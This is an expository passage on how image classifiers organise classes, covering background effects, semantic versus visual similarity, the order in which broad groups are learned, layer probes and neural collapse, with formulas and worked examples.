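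The researchers also edited photographs. Adding water led the network with the sparse layer to classify images of other things as "snorkel", and adding a chain-link fence led it to classify them as "ballplayer". With the original final layer, the prediction changed in only some cases. The published examples are few and were made by hand.

These experiments show that particular features and patterns cause particular answers. Under the linear formula, removing a feature also lowers the scores of all classes with a positive weight on it. The features' verbal labels are less certain, because a feature that annotators call "water" may instead respond to a blue, rippled texture, or to several things that usually occur together.

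Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, examined how many of the important features belong to the object. For 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five features that contributed most to the class score in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A feature's contribution was its average value over images the network assigned to the class, multiplied by its weight in the template. Five workers judged whether each feature belonged to the object, using the images that activated it most and maps of the regions that activated it.

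The workers placed 1,000 of the 1,160 features on the main object and 160 on a separate object or the background. One of the 160 was "fingers" for the class "band aid". In total, 93 of the classes (40%) had at least one feature that was not on the main object. The sample consisted of the classes that were easiest and hardest for networks to classify, so this share may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

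Singla and Feizi then added noise to the regions that activated each feature and measured the accuracy of standard networks. For drakes (male ducks), noise in the regions outside the bird reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, whereas noise on the bird reduced it by less than 5%. Across all the classes, the two kinds of noise reduced the accuracy of the four standard networks tested by about the same amount. Standard networks thus depend on an object's surroundings, even though most of the features that people examined lie on the object itself.

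### Scenery

In networks with global average pooling, the surroundings enter the score by simple addition. The feature vector h is the average of the vectors hₚ at n positions in the image, so

v = Wh + b = (1/n) Σₚ (Whₚ + b)

Each logit is the average of the scores that the final layer would give each position separately. In the invented classifier, a patch of plain water, (0, 1, 0, 0), adds 1 to the score for each shark and subtracts 1 from the score for the baseball, so it makes the baseball less likely but doesn't help distinguish the sharks. A photograph of empty sea with h = (0, 3, 0, 0) gets logits of 3, 3 and −3, which give probabilities of 0.499 for each shark and 0.001 for the baseball.

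Bersch and colleagues found the same pattern in real classifiers. They first built a common measure of distance between ImageNet classes from the templates of their ten classifiers. For each network, the distance between two classes was

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Putting the ten sets of distances on the same scale and averaging them gave a matrix in which the hen's nearest neighbours were other birds, the holster's were weapons, and the coral reef's were sea creatures.

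Next, the researchers removed the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used software to fill the gap by extending the surroundings, and checked each result by eye. Six representative networks still named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% by chance. About 25% of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Some of the other answers named what was visible, such as "seashore" or "valley". When the researchers instead kept the object and put it on a plain or noisy background, accuracy dropped by 12 to 16 percentage points, so the networks still relied mostly on the object.

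To test what happens when object and scenery conflict, Bersch and colleagues made 953,862 images by pasting objects from 918 classes into 260 of the emptied backgrounds. For each background, they ranked the pasted objects by their distance from the class originally there. Accuracy fell as this distance grew in all 35 networks tested, by 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest 25 ranks. The average drop shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points after they accounted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out, so pasting artefacts explain at most part of the drop.

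The trend holds on average, but accuracy rose with distance for 76 of the 260 backgrounds, more often in human settings than in natural ones. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a forest creates narrower expectations than a room, but they didn't test this.

One possible objection is circularity, because the distances come from classifiers and the test subjects are classifiers too. The drop was 15.4 points for the eight tested networks that had contributed templates, and 13.3 points for 21 networks from other families, which makes direct overlap an unlikely cause. The researchers also repeated the analysis with other definitions of distance:

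| Source of the distance between classes | Accuracy from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Templates of ten classifiers | falls by 14.5 points |
| New templates trained on features from three networks that had learned without labels | falls by 12.0 points |
| Direct comparison of images by DINOv2 features | falls, then ends 2.2 points above its start |
| CLIP's vectors for the class names | falls, then ends above its start |
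| Number of steps in WordNet | U-shaped |

In the table, DINOv2's features produced a steady decline when the researchers passed them through templates trained to separate the ImageNet classes, but not when they compared the images directly. The effect therefore seems to depend on the directions that distinguish classes, rather than on relatedness in general. The measure that Bersch and colleagues call "semantic distance" differs from distance in meaning as measured with WordNet or a language model, and nobody has compared it with human judgments.

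They also looked inside a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to find where information about the object is lost. This network gathers information from its patches in a separate vector, called the class token, rather than averaging them, and passes that vector to the final layer. When they applied the final layer to each patch as well, they found images that the network misclassified even though many patches gave the right class. In 98.7% of these cases, the right class was among the network's top five predictions, usually in second place.

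Bersch and colleagues raised accuracy by 5.7 points with a rule that sometimes swapped the top two answers, based partly on how compactly each answer's patches were grouped in the image. They tuned the rule on the same images they used to measure accuracy, so the gain shows that usable evidence was present, but not how much a practical correction would improve accuracy. They do not establish what causes the failure.

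These tests show that scenery changes class scores and favours the object that usually appears in it, along with similar classes. They don't measure how much of the similarity between two templates comes from scenery. Sharks and whales share both fins and water, and separating the two influences would require training networks on photographs that pair animals with settings at random.

### Do related things look alike?

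The mechanism relies on visible features, so it produces a semantic order only to the extent that related things look alike or appear in similar places. Deselaers and Ferrari, in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet* (2011), tested whether they do before deep networks became common, using an early version of ImageNet with 9.4 million images in 14,791 categories. They described each image mainly with GIST, a fixed recipe that records the strength and direction of edges in each cell of a grid. GIST isn't trained on categories, so it can't have learned a semantic order from them.

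For the distance in meaning between categories S and T, they used

D(S, T) = 2 log p(A) − log p(S) − log p(T)

where A is the most specific category that contains both, and p is the share of all images that a category contains. The distance is small when A is barely larger than S and T. Carnivores are 3.87 from primates and 9.04 from fish.

The average visual distance between categories increased steadily with their distance in meaning. Cropping the images to the object changed the curve at both ends. Close categories, such as dogs and horses, often have the same background, which makes whole photographs look more alike than the animals in them. Beyond a certain distance in meaning, the cropped objects stopped becoming more different. Whole photographs continued to diverge because animals and manufactured objects appear in different places, so the link between visual distance and meaning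 at this range came mostly from backgrounds.

The link was also weaker for categories that people define by function. Deselaers and Ferrari measured how well a single typical image could represent a category. Natural categories such as the Atlantic manta did best, while grates were among the worst, since a grate can cover almost anything.

Their curves show averages over many pairs of categories, which can rise smoothly even if individual pairs scatter widely. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, tested whether semantic and visual similarity rank individual pairs in the same order, using all pairs of CIFAR-100 classes. They combined five measures of closeness in WordNet into one score and five measures of visual similarity into another. The WordNet measures agreed closely with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, but the visual measures hardly agreed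 (0.17), so visual similarity has no single obvious definition.

The combined scores correlated at 0.23. Knowing only whether two classes are the same or different gave 0.17, so the WordNet tree added little. One of the five visual measures, how often a trained ResNet-32 confused two classes, correlated with WordNet at 0.39 on its own, so simpler image comparisons probably correlate with meaning at less than 0.23. Brust and Denzler attribute the higher figure for confusions to the network's capacity for abstraction. This fits the finding that training made CLIP's vectors follow WordNet much more closely than raw pixels do. However, Brust and Denzler's experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the network differs from the other measures in many ways.

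WordNet and visual similarity disagree in both directions. Orchids and sunflowers are close in WordNet because both are flowers, but they don't look much alike. The three strongest disagreements each paired "forest" with an animal that is far from it in WordNet but is usually photographed against a forest-like background. Brust and Denzler note that some of this conflict comes from reducing a photograph to one noun. "Deer" and "forest" are distant concepts, but a full description of a deer photograph would probably mention the trees.

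## When in training do the groups appear?

Broad groups appear first. An image classifier learns to tell animals from man-made objects within the first few epochs (passes through the training images), while finer distinctions take much longer. Theorists have derived this order for a simplified network, and experimenters have observed it in several kinds of ImageNet classifier. Their results differ on which layers separate the broad groups.

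### A network simple enough to solve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the whole course of learning for a deep linear network. It has two layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them:

h = W₁x and ŷ = W₂h

The input x has a 1 in the position assigned to an item, such as a canary, and zeros elsewhere. The output ŷ is the network's estimate of the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. The hidden vector h corresponds to the feature vector of a classifier. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the true properties y.

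If the learning steps are small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the course of learning depends on the average of yxᵀ over the training examples. This table, the input-output correlation matrix, records how strongly each property goes with each item. Its singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simpler tables, called modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern over the items, v, to a pattern over the properties, u. The patterns have length 1 and lie at right angles to those of the other modes. The singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for.

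When the weights start out small and random, the modes develop almost independently. Suppose that a mode has strength c in the first layer and d in the second. Then

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd) and τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

where τ is a constant that grows as the learning steps shrink. The term s − cd is the part of the mode that the network still has to learn. Each layer's growth is this remainder multiplied by the strength of the other layer, so neither layer can learn quickly while the other is weak. Small initial weights keep c and d roughly equal, and their product a = cd then follows

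τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is near zero, fastest when a is half of s, and slow again near the end. With an initial strength of a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A mode with singular value s takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to grow from a tiny strength ε to within ε of its final value. The logarithm changes little between modes, so doubling the singular value roughly halves the learning time. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) repeats this calculation for a hierarchical dataset and finds that it almost exactly matches the actual training of a linear network.

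The order depends on the network having two layers. In a network with a single layer of weights that start near zero, each mode grows as s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), so all modes reach half their final strength at the same time, about 0.69τ, whatever their singular values.

### Two animals and two plants

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with four items and seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
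|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two with the other member of its group and one with each item in the other group. The squared singular value of a mode is the sum of these counts for the canary, with a plus sign for items on the canary's side of the split and a minus sign for items on the other side. The animal-plant split gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The canary-salmon split leaves out the plants and gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the oak-rose split gives 1 by the same reasoning. The mode in which all four items have the same sign gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7.

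With an initial strength of 0.0001, the value Saxe and colleagues used in their simulation, the learning curve gives these times:

| Mode | Singular value | Half learned at | Share learned at 3.5τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.9τ | 100% |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.8τ | 91% |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6τ | 10% |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6τ | 10% |

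(Saxe and colleagues also multiply the table of properties by a constant, which mainly changes the overall speed.)

At 3.5τ the network has nearly finished separating animals from plants but has barely begun to separate the canary from the salmon. Its estimate of "flies" is 0.53 for the canary, 0.43 for the salmon and 0.02 for the oak. The estimate for the salmon later falls back to zero as the network learns the difference between the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to children's temporary false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

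The hidden vectors separate in the same order. An item's coordinate along a mode is √a times its entry in v. At 3.5τ the canary is 0.44 from the salmon and 1.30 from the oak, and at the end of training the distances are 1.41 and 1.65. The ratio of the canary-oak distance to the canary-salmon distance starts at 1, peaks at about 4 near 2.7τ and ends at 1.17. The contrast between the groups is therefore strongest partway through training, although the canary remains closer to the salmon than to the oak.

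Saxe and colleagues also analysed data generated by a branching tree, to show that the result doesn't depend on a handmade table. Each property starts with a random value at the top and has a small probability of flipping at each branch on the way down to the items. Items that separate late in the tree share more properties, and broader splits always have larger singular values. If every branching point has the same number of branches, the time needed to learn a split grows exponentially with its depth in the tree.

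Other data can produce a different order. If groups at an intermediate level tend to have opposite properties, rather than just different ones, the splits at that level can have the largest singular values and be learned first. The network first learns whatever accounts for most of the data. In tree-like data that is usually the broadest split, but the network has no built-in bias toward broad categories.

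### What the linear model leaves out

The model's task is almost the reverse of image classification. Its inputs have nothing in common, and its targets contain the shared properties. In image classification, the labels have nothing in common, so any similarity between classes has to come from the photographs. If neither the inputs nor the targets had anything in common, all the singular values would be equal and no group would appear first.

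The theory partly applies to image classifiers. With photographs as inputs and labels as targets, each row of the input-output matrix is the average input of one class, multiplied by the share of images in that class. If animals look more like each other than like vehicles, the split between animals and vehicles gets a large singular value. Deselaers and Ferrari's measurements suggest that this condition holds on average. But with photographs the inputs are correlated, which breaks the assumption that allowed each mode to develop separately.

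Correlated inputs can also cause a network to learn some groups before others, even if the network isn't deep. A single layer of weights learns faster along directions in which its inputs vary more. If the largest differences among photographs separate broad groups, even a shallow network would learn those groups first. Finding this order in a deep classifier therefore doesn't show that the mechanism described by Saxe and colleagues produced it.

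The loss function differs too. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, analysed a two-layer linear network with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. Softmax makes the growth of each mode depend on the strengths of all the others, so the modes no longer follow independent S-shaped curves. The two losses give matching dynamics only in special cases, such as early in training, when the weights are still small. The broad groups should emerge during this period, so the choice of loss may matter less for them than for the finer groups. Garrod and colleagues' model can't be used to test this, because its inputs have no similarities between classes. They prove that training in their model ends in neural collapse.

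A linear network also can't compute most of the functions that recognising photographs requires. Saxe and colleagues claim only a qualitative match with nonlinear networks. They point to an earlier simulation in which a nonlinear network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then individual items. The solution assumes that the network starts with almost no knowledge, so it doesn't cover the further training of a network that already recognises images.

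### Confusions in the first epochs

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, looked for the order in the mistakes of real classifiers. They used a table called a confusion matrix to record how often publicly available ImageNet networks mistook each class for another. When they put similar classes next to each other, more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and one for man-made objects. Each block contained smaller blocks of more closely related classes.

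If errors were random, only about half would fall inside two blocks of equal size. Rearranging a table to put confused classes next to each other makes blocks easier to find, but Alsallakh and colleagues found the same grouping when they arranged the classes by WordNet instead.

They then trained AlexNet and plotted the matrix after different epochs. The two main blocks were already visible after the first epoch. During the second epoch, the blocks separated more clearly and subgroups began to emerge. By the end of training, the remaining confusions were mostly within narrow groups. In *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 also separated natural from man-made things fairly well after one epoch, though the unequal sizes of the two groups account for part of that result.

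### Random groups as a control

Accuracy on broad groups could be high early in training simply because there are few groups to choose from, so many wrong answers fall in the right group by chance. For example, a network that mistakes a hammerhead for a terrier has still correctly classified it as an animal.

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained two ResNets, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a small convolutional network (MobileNet-V3) on the usual 1,000 ImageNet labels. (A hypernym is a more general term, as "dog" is for "bulldog".) After each epoch, they also scored the same predictions on three superclasses: 522 classes of man-made objects, 398 of animals and 80 of everything else. To measure how much of the superclass accuracy comes from luck, they compared it with the accuracy on three groups of the same sizes, to which they had assigned the 1,000 classes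 at random.

If p is the accuracy on the 1,000 classes and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the groups' shares of the images, the expected accuracy on random groups is

p + (1 − p)(q₁² + q₂² + q₃²)

The first term covers images whose exact class is right. The second covers errors that land in the right group by chance, since an image comes from group 1 with probability q₁ and a random wrong answer falls in that group with the same probability. For these group sizes the sum of squares is 0.437, so a network that picked a wrong class at random for every image would still get the group right about 44% of the time.

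The fully trained ResNet-50 classified 79% of images correctly. At that accuracy, the formula predicts 88.2% for random groups, close to the 87.6% that Malashin and colleagues measured. The network scored 97.7% on the WordNet superclasses, so about 89% of its errors were within the correct superclass.

ResNet-50 also reached 95% of its final accuracy much sooner on the WordNet superclasses (6 epochs) than on the random groups (64 epochs). Accuracy on the random groups can improve only when the network gets more individual classes right. By the formula, it reaches the 95% mark when accuracy on the 1,000 classes is about 70%, most of the way to its final value. Superclass accuracy reached its 95% mark long before that because the network's early mistakes were already mostly between related classes.

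Malashin and colleagues repeated the comparison with other groupings. These are the numbers of epochs ResNet-50 took to reach 95% of its final accuracy:

| Grouping | WordNet groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| All classes, 3 groups | 6 | 64 |
| All classes, 72 groups | 31 | 114 |
| Animals only, 2 groups | 6 | 46 |
| Animals only, 4 groups | 13 | 105 |
| Animals only, 8 groups | 25 | 114 |
| Animals only, 18 groups | 48 | 114 |

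Smaller groups took longer, as expected from the theory. But the random groups also took longer as their number rose from 2 to 8, because lucky guesses helped less. Comparing WordNet groups of different sizes would therefore mix the effect of meaning with the effect of guessing, and only the difference between the two columns isolates the effect of meaning. The exact numbers also depend on the training schedule, which gradually reduced the learning rate over 200 epochs.

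All four networks learned the WordNet superclasses faster than the random groups. The effect was weaker for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, whose superclasses are small and sometimes arbitrary (vehicles, for example, are split between two).

Malashin and colleagues suggest that features common to many classes are active on more images, so training strengthens them sooner. Large singular values play a similar role in the linear model, but they didn't calculate singular values for ImageNet or use them to predict the order in which the groups appear. They did test another explanation, that networks recognise broad groups from coarse outlines early in training and learn to use fine detail later. If so, blurring the images should do less harm early in training than late. They compared epochs 10 and 195 of ResNet-50, and epochs 5 and 140 of the vision transformer, and found no such tendency.

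### A peak in the middle of training

Accuracy on superclasses shows only whether errors stay within a group. To see how the classes are arranged, Malashin and colleagues compared distances between classes in ResNet-50 with the number of steps between them in WordNet. They counted two classes as close if images of one tended to have an image of the other nearby. The correlation between the two sets of distances rose quickly in the first five epochs. It peaked at about 0.6 in the upper layers midway through training, then began to fall.

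The value of 0.6 depends on how the researchers processed the vectors. Classes didn't appear to become better separated during training when measured with Euclidean distances, so the researchers first used UMAP to reduce the vectors to ten dimensions. Ten dimensions can preserve more than a two-dimensional map can, but long distances are still unreliable. The researchers used the same procedure at every epoch, so the rise and fall is more informative than the peak value.

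Malashin and colleagues interpret the fall as the network removing information about relations between classes, which would end in neural collapse. Superclass accuracy continued to improve until the end of training, so the network did not become worse at telling broad groups apart. In the four-item example, the contrast between groups also peaks and then shrinks as the finer splits are learned, but the order of the distances never changes. In a real network, where distances vary more irregularly, a similar loss of contrast could lower the correlation with WordNet.

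### Which layers separate the broad groups?

Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the broad groups to the early layers. In AlexNet, the responses of these layers settled within the first two epochs, when the broad blocks appeared in the confusion matrix, while deeper layers kept changing. The timing alone is weak evidence for their explanation, because a deeper layer can separate animals from vehicles while it is still changing.

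Alsallakh and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that classes become easier to separate linearly with each deeper layer. Alsallakh and colleagues scored their probes on groups as well as on single classes. They report that early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the output layer did, while fine-grained groups required deeper layers.

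Based on this finding, they added branches to AlexNet that trained the first layer to distinguish three broad groups and later layers to distinguish more. The right class was missing from the network's top five answers for 13.0% of images, down from 19.6%. So early layers can learn broad groups when trained to, and this seems to help, but the result doesn't show that they separate those groups in an ordinary network. The experiment also had no version with random groups, so the gain may have come partly from giving the early layers a more direct training signal.

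Malashin and colleagues found that upper layers were better at both broad and fine classes. In a trained ResNet-18, probes reached these accuracies on the three superclasses:

| Activations | Superclass accuracy |
|---|---|
| First group of layers | 73.2% |
| Second group | 79.6% |
| Third group | 87.7% |
| Fourth group | 95.5% |
| Logits | 95.8% |

Always answering "man-made object" would score 52%, so the first layers contain some information about the superclasses, but far less than the last layers. The pattern was similar in ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. The transformer's first layers even gave better results early in training than at the end.

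Both studies trained probes on individual classes and then scored them on groups, but they used different scores. Alsallakh and colleagues used recall, the share of a group's images that the probe assigns to any class in that group. Recall ignores images that the probe wrongly adds to the group, so a probe that assigned every image to an animal class would have perfect recall for animals. Malashin and colleagues used accuracy across all three groups, which counts those mistakes. They also published figures for each layer, whereas Alsallakh and colleagues say only that the early layers are "close to the output layer".

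The networks also differed in depth and accuracy. AlexNet has only eight layers, so a larger share of its processing is complete by an early layer than in a ResNet-50. Its final accuracy was also lower, at 57% compared with 70% for the ResNet-18, which may have left a smaller gap between its early layers and its output.

Malashin and colleagues trained most of their probes on only ten images per class, which could put early layers at a disadvantage. For ResNet-18 they also trained probes on the full training set, which did considerably better, but early layers still did worse than later ones. Their result has more support because it holds across three networks and two ways of training the probes. Neither study applied both scores to the same network, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of recall.

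The broad groups also appear late in the network when measured without probes. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) looked for regions where the vectors of many images lie close together in a trained ResNet-152. At layer 142 there were two large clusters, one of animals and one of man-made objects. Over the next few layers these split into groups of similar classes, and by layer 152 there was roughly one cluster per class. Broad groups therefore appear before narrow ones across layers as well as during training, but in this model both appear near the end of the network.

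The 2025 thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, which includes the same analysis, describes the first layers as erasing any clusters in the raw images. An image's nearest neighbours in these layers are mainly pictures with simple geometrical shapes. A probe can still tell animals from man-made objects better than chance there, because it needs only a direction along which the two tend to differ, not separate clusters.

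## Does long training erase the relations between classes?

Long training weakens the relations between classes. In theory, it can erase them by ending in neural collapse, a state in which all classes are equally far apart, so a cat is no closer to a dog than to a truck. Researchers have come close to this state on small datasets, but ImageNet classifiers have stayed well short of it, and ordinary training leaves much of these relations in place.

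### The four properties of neural collapse

The loss stays above zero even after a network classifies every training image correctly, so further training keeps changing the weights. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training and found that networks tend towards four properties during it. In the formulas, μ_c is the mean of class c, μ_G is the global mean and m_c = μ_c − μ_G is the centred class mean.

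| Property | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | All training images of a class get the same feature vector | Σ_W → 0 |
| NC2 | Centred class means have equal lengths and equal, maximal angles | ‖m_c‖ − ‖m_c′‖ → 0 and cos(m_c, m_c′) → −1/(C − 1) |
| NC3 | Class templates become proportional to centred class means | W/‖W‖ − Mᵀ/‖M‖ → 0 |
| NC4 | The network picks the class with the nearest mean | argmax_c (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖ |

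Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training images. M is the matrix whose columns are the centred class means. The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF.

The value −1/(C − 1) follows from the centring. Centred means add up to zero when every class has the same number of images. If they all have length L and every pair has the same cosine q, the squared length of their sum is

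C L² + C(C − 1) L² q = 0

which gives q = −1/(C − 1).

| Number of classes | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 100 | −0.010 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° |

Since centring alone fixes the average, the evidence for collapse lies in how little the cosines vary from pair to pair.

A fully collapsed network would assign the great white and baseball classes exactly the same logit for a training photograph of a hammerhead. Each strip that Bendale and Boult drew would have one bright column and a uniform colour everywhere else. Papyan and colleagues conclude that such a network would be no more likely to confuse some pairs of classes than others.

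### How close did ImageNet come?

Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets: MNIST and SVHN (both of digits), FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They tried 10 learning rates for each network on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, for a total of 480 models. For each combination of network and dataset, they kept the model with the lowest test error in the last epoch.

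The researchers trained the networks for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. The networks reached the terminal phase well before training ended, with that phase defined as 99.6% training accuracy on ImageNet and 99.9% on the others. The researchers didn't use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering images so that the network rarely sees the same picture twice. Without it, a network can more easily fit every training image. They also used the same number of images for every class, which limited ImageNet to 600 per class.

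To measure NC1, they compared the spread within classes to the spread between them:

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks a generalised inverse and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The ratio fell during training and kept falling long after the training error reached zero. The lengths of the class means also became more equal, as did the angles between the means.

A falling ratio can still be far from zero. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts the values in these plots at about 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. Malashin and colleagues describe the convergence on ImageNet as only moderate. The networks therefore collapsed least on ImageNet, the dataset with the richest set of related classes.

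When there are many classes, measures of angle averaged over all pairs can hide the relations between them. Papyan and colleagues plotted two such measures, the standard deviation of the cosines and their average distance from the limit of −1/(C − 1). Suppose that each of 1,000 classes has ten close relatives with a cosine of 0.5 and is about equally far from all the others. Related pairs would make up just 1% of all pairs, so the average distance from the limit would be only about 0.01 and the standard deviation about 0.05. These values would look close to collapse even though every class still had ten close relatives.

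Continuing to train past zero training error raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points over all combinations. On ImageNet, VGG improved from 47.3% to 50.1%, but ResNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5% and DenseNet from 65.0% to 62.4%. Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that reached 79%, so an engineer would not choose to deploy the networks in the collapse experiment.

### Why theory predicts equal spacing

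For an image of class y, the cross-entropy loss can be written in terms of the gaps between the logits:

ℓ = log(1 + Σ exp(vₖ − v_y)), summed over the wrong classes k

The exponential grows so steeply that one high wrong score adds more to the loss than another low one takes away. The invented hammerhead photograph has logits of 8 for the hammerhead, 4 for the great white and −3 for the baseball, and its loss is 0.0182. If both wrong classes scored 0.5, their average, the loss would be 0.0011, about a sixteenth as much. In this comparison, the extra score that the great white gets for resembling a hammerhead increases the loss.

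A network could remove this cost if it were free to give each photograph any feature vector it liked. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) makes exactly this assumption. Its unconstrained-features model drops all the layers below the last one and treats the feature vectors themselves as adjustable numbers. Training then means choosing W, b and the feature vectors h₁ to h_N so as to minimise

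(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(Whᵢ + b, yᵢ) + λ₁‖W‖² + λ₂‖H‖² + λ₃‖b‖²

where H is the table of all the feature vectors. The last three terms are penalties on size, known as weight decay. Without them, the loss could fall forever as the numbers grew.

Equal wrong scores minimize the loss for a given average gap, and the size penalties favour the arrangement that achieves the widest gaps with the shortest vectors. That arrangement is the simplex ETF, with each feature vector pointing along its own class's template. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that the model has no other global minimum. At every other point where the slope is zero, the loss still decreases in some direction, so training can't get stuck in a worse local minimum.

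Papyan and colleagues derive the same arrangement in another way. They treat class means of limited length as signals sent over a noisy channel and look for the set that a receiver would mix up least often. As the noise becomes very small, the best set is a simplex ETF.

Neither argument refers to the images. The formula above contains no pixels, so its solution is the same for cats, dogs and trucks as for three sets of unrelated pictures. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) make this objection in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* and note that an earlier experiment with random labels supported the prediction that collapse can happen whatever the images are. In a real network, one set of weights computes all the feature vectors from the pixels. Photographs of hammerheads and great whites start out with similar vectors, and training has to change the weights to separate them. The model describes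 the feature vectors a sufficiently flexible network would eventually produce, but not how long it would have to train to produce them.

### Ten classes recovered from five labels

To test whether features still reflect differences between images after collapse, Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five labels without regard to meaning. Airplanes shared a label with dogs, for example, and cats with ships. The features of a ResNet-18 trained on these labels collapsed into five clusters whose means approached a simplex ETF. If the collapse had been complete, a cat and a ship would have had the same feature vector.

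Even after 1,000 epochs, images from the same original class remained closer to each other than to images from the other class that shared their label. Early in training, the vectors formed ten clusters, one for each original class, which later merged into five.

Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels. Within each of the five clusters, they reduced the feature vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE and split them into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm. They used the ten groups as labels to train a new linear classifier on the original feature vectors. Since the groups had no names, they tried the possible matches between groups and classes and kept the best. The classifier correctly classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start.

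Choosing the best match can't explain this result, because splitting each cluster at random would give only about half that accuracy. Although t-SNE tends to exaggerate clusters, that alone would not make the groups agree with classes the network was never taught.

The surviving differences can be very small. Suppose that cats lie near 0.99 along some axis and ships near 1.01, each with a scatter of 0.001, while another label lies at −1. On a plot that includes all three, cats and ships look like a single point. A clustering algorithm run only on the cats and ships can still separate them easily, because the gap between the two groups is twenty times the scatter within them.

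How well the classes within a superclass stay apart depends on how different they are. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles ended up mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. When the classes were instead grouped at random into 20 superclasses, those within each superclass were much easier to tell apart.

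The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

### Distances between labels

Recovering cats and ships from a shared label shows that a network keeps differences *within* a label. The merged classes can't be used to test whether distances *between* labels also survive, such as whether "cat" stays closer to "dog" than to "truck", because a label that combines cats with ships isn't obviously similar to any other label.

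In another, more direct test, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, such as "cat 1" and "cat 2". Under neural collapse, cat 1 would end up as far from cat 2 as from either half of the trucks. The network's representations first formed ten clusters, one per original class, and later began to separate into twenty. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other labels, though the difference had shrunk.

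Cat 1 and cat 2 are as closely related as two labels can be. No visible feature separates them, so the network can tell them apart only by memorising individual photographs. Training may push cats and dogs apart more easily, because they differ visibly.

Equal spacing is impossible when a network has too few features for its number of classes. Three vectors can form equal angles of 120° in a plane, and four can do so at about 109.5° in three-dimensional space. In general, a simplex ETF in d dimensions can contain at most d + 1 vectors. A ResNet-18 with 512 features could therefore space at most 513 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes equally.

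Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out what replaces the simplex ETF in such networks. They consider feature vectors and templates of length 1, a common constraint when there are many classes. The best arrangement maximises the smallest distance between any template and the set of all weighted averages of the others. A ResNet-18 with only ten features, trained on CIFAR-100, approached this arrangement when the softmax temperature was low.

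In such an arrangement, some classes may be closer together than others, so it matters which class takes which place. Jiang and colleagues studied this with a ResNet-18 that had two features and four classes: automobile, cat, dog and truck. The best arrangement puts the templates at the corners of a square, where each class has two neighbours at 90° and one class directly opposite. The cat and the dog were neighbours in all five training runs.

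They also fixed the templates in advance and trained only the features. With the cat opposite the dog, test accuracy was 89.95%. The two layouts that made them neighbours reached 91.90% and 92.13%. Placing similar classes side by side apparently helped the network, at least in such a small feature space.

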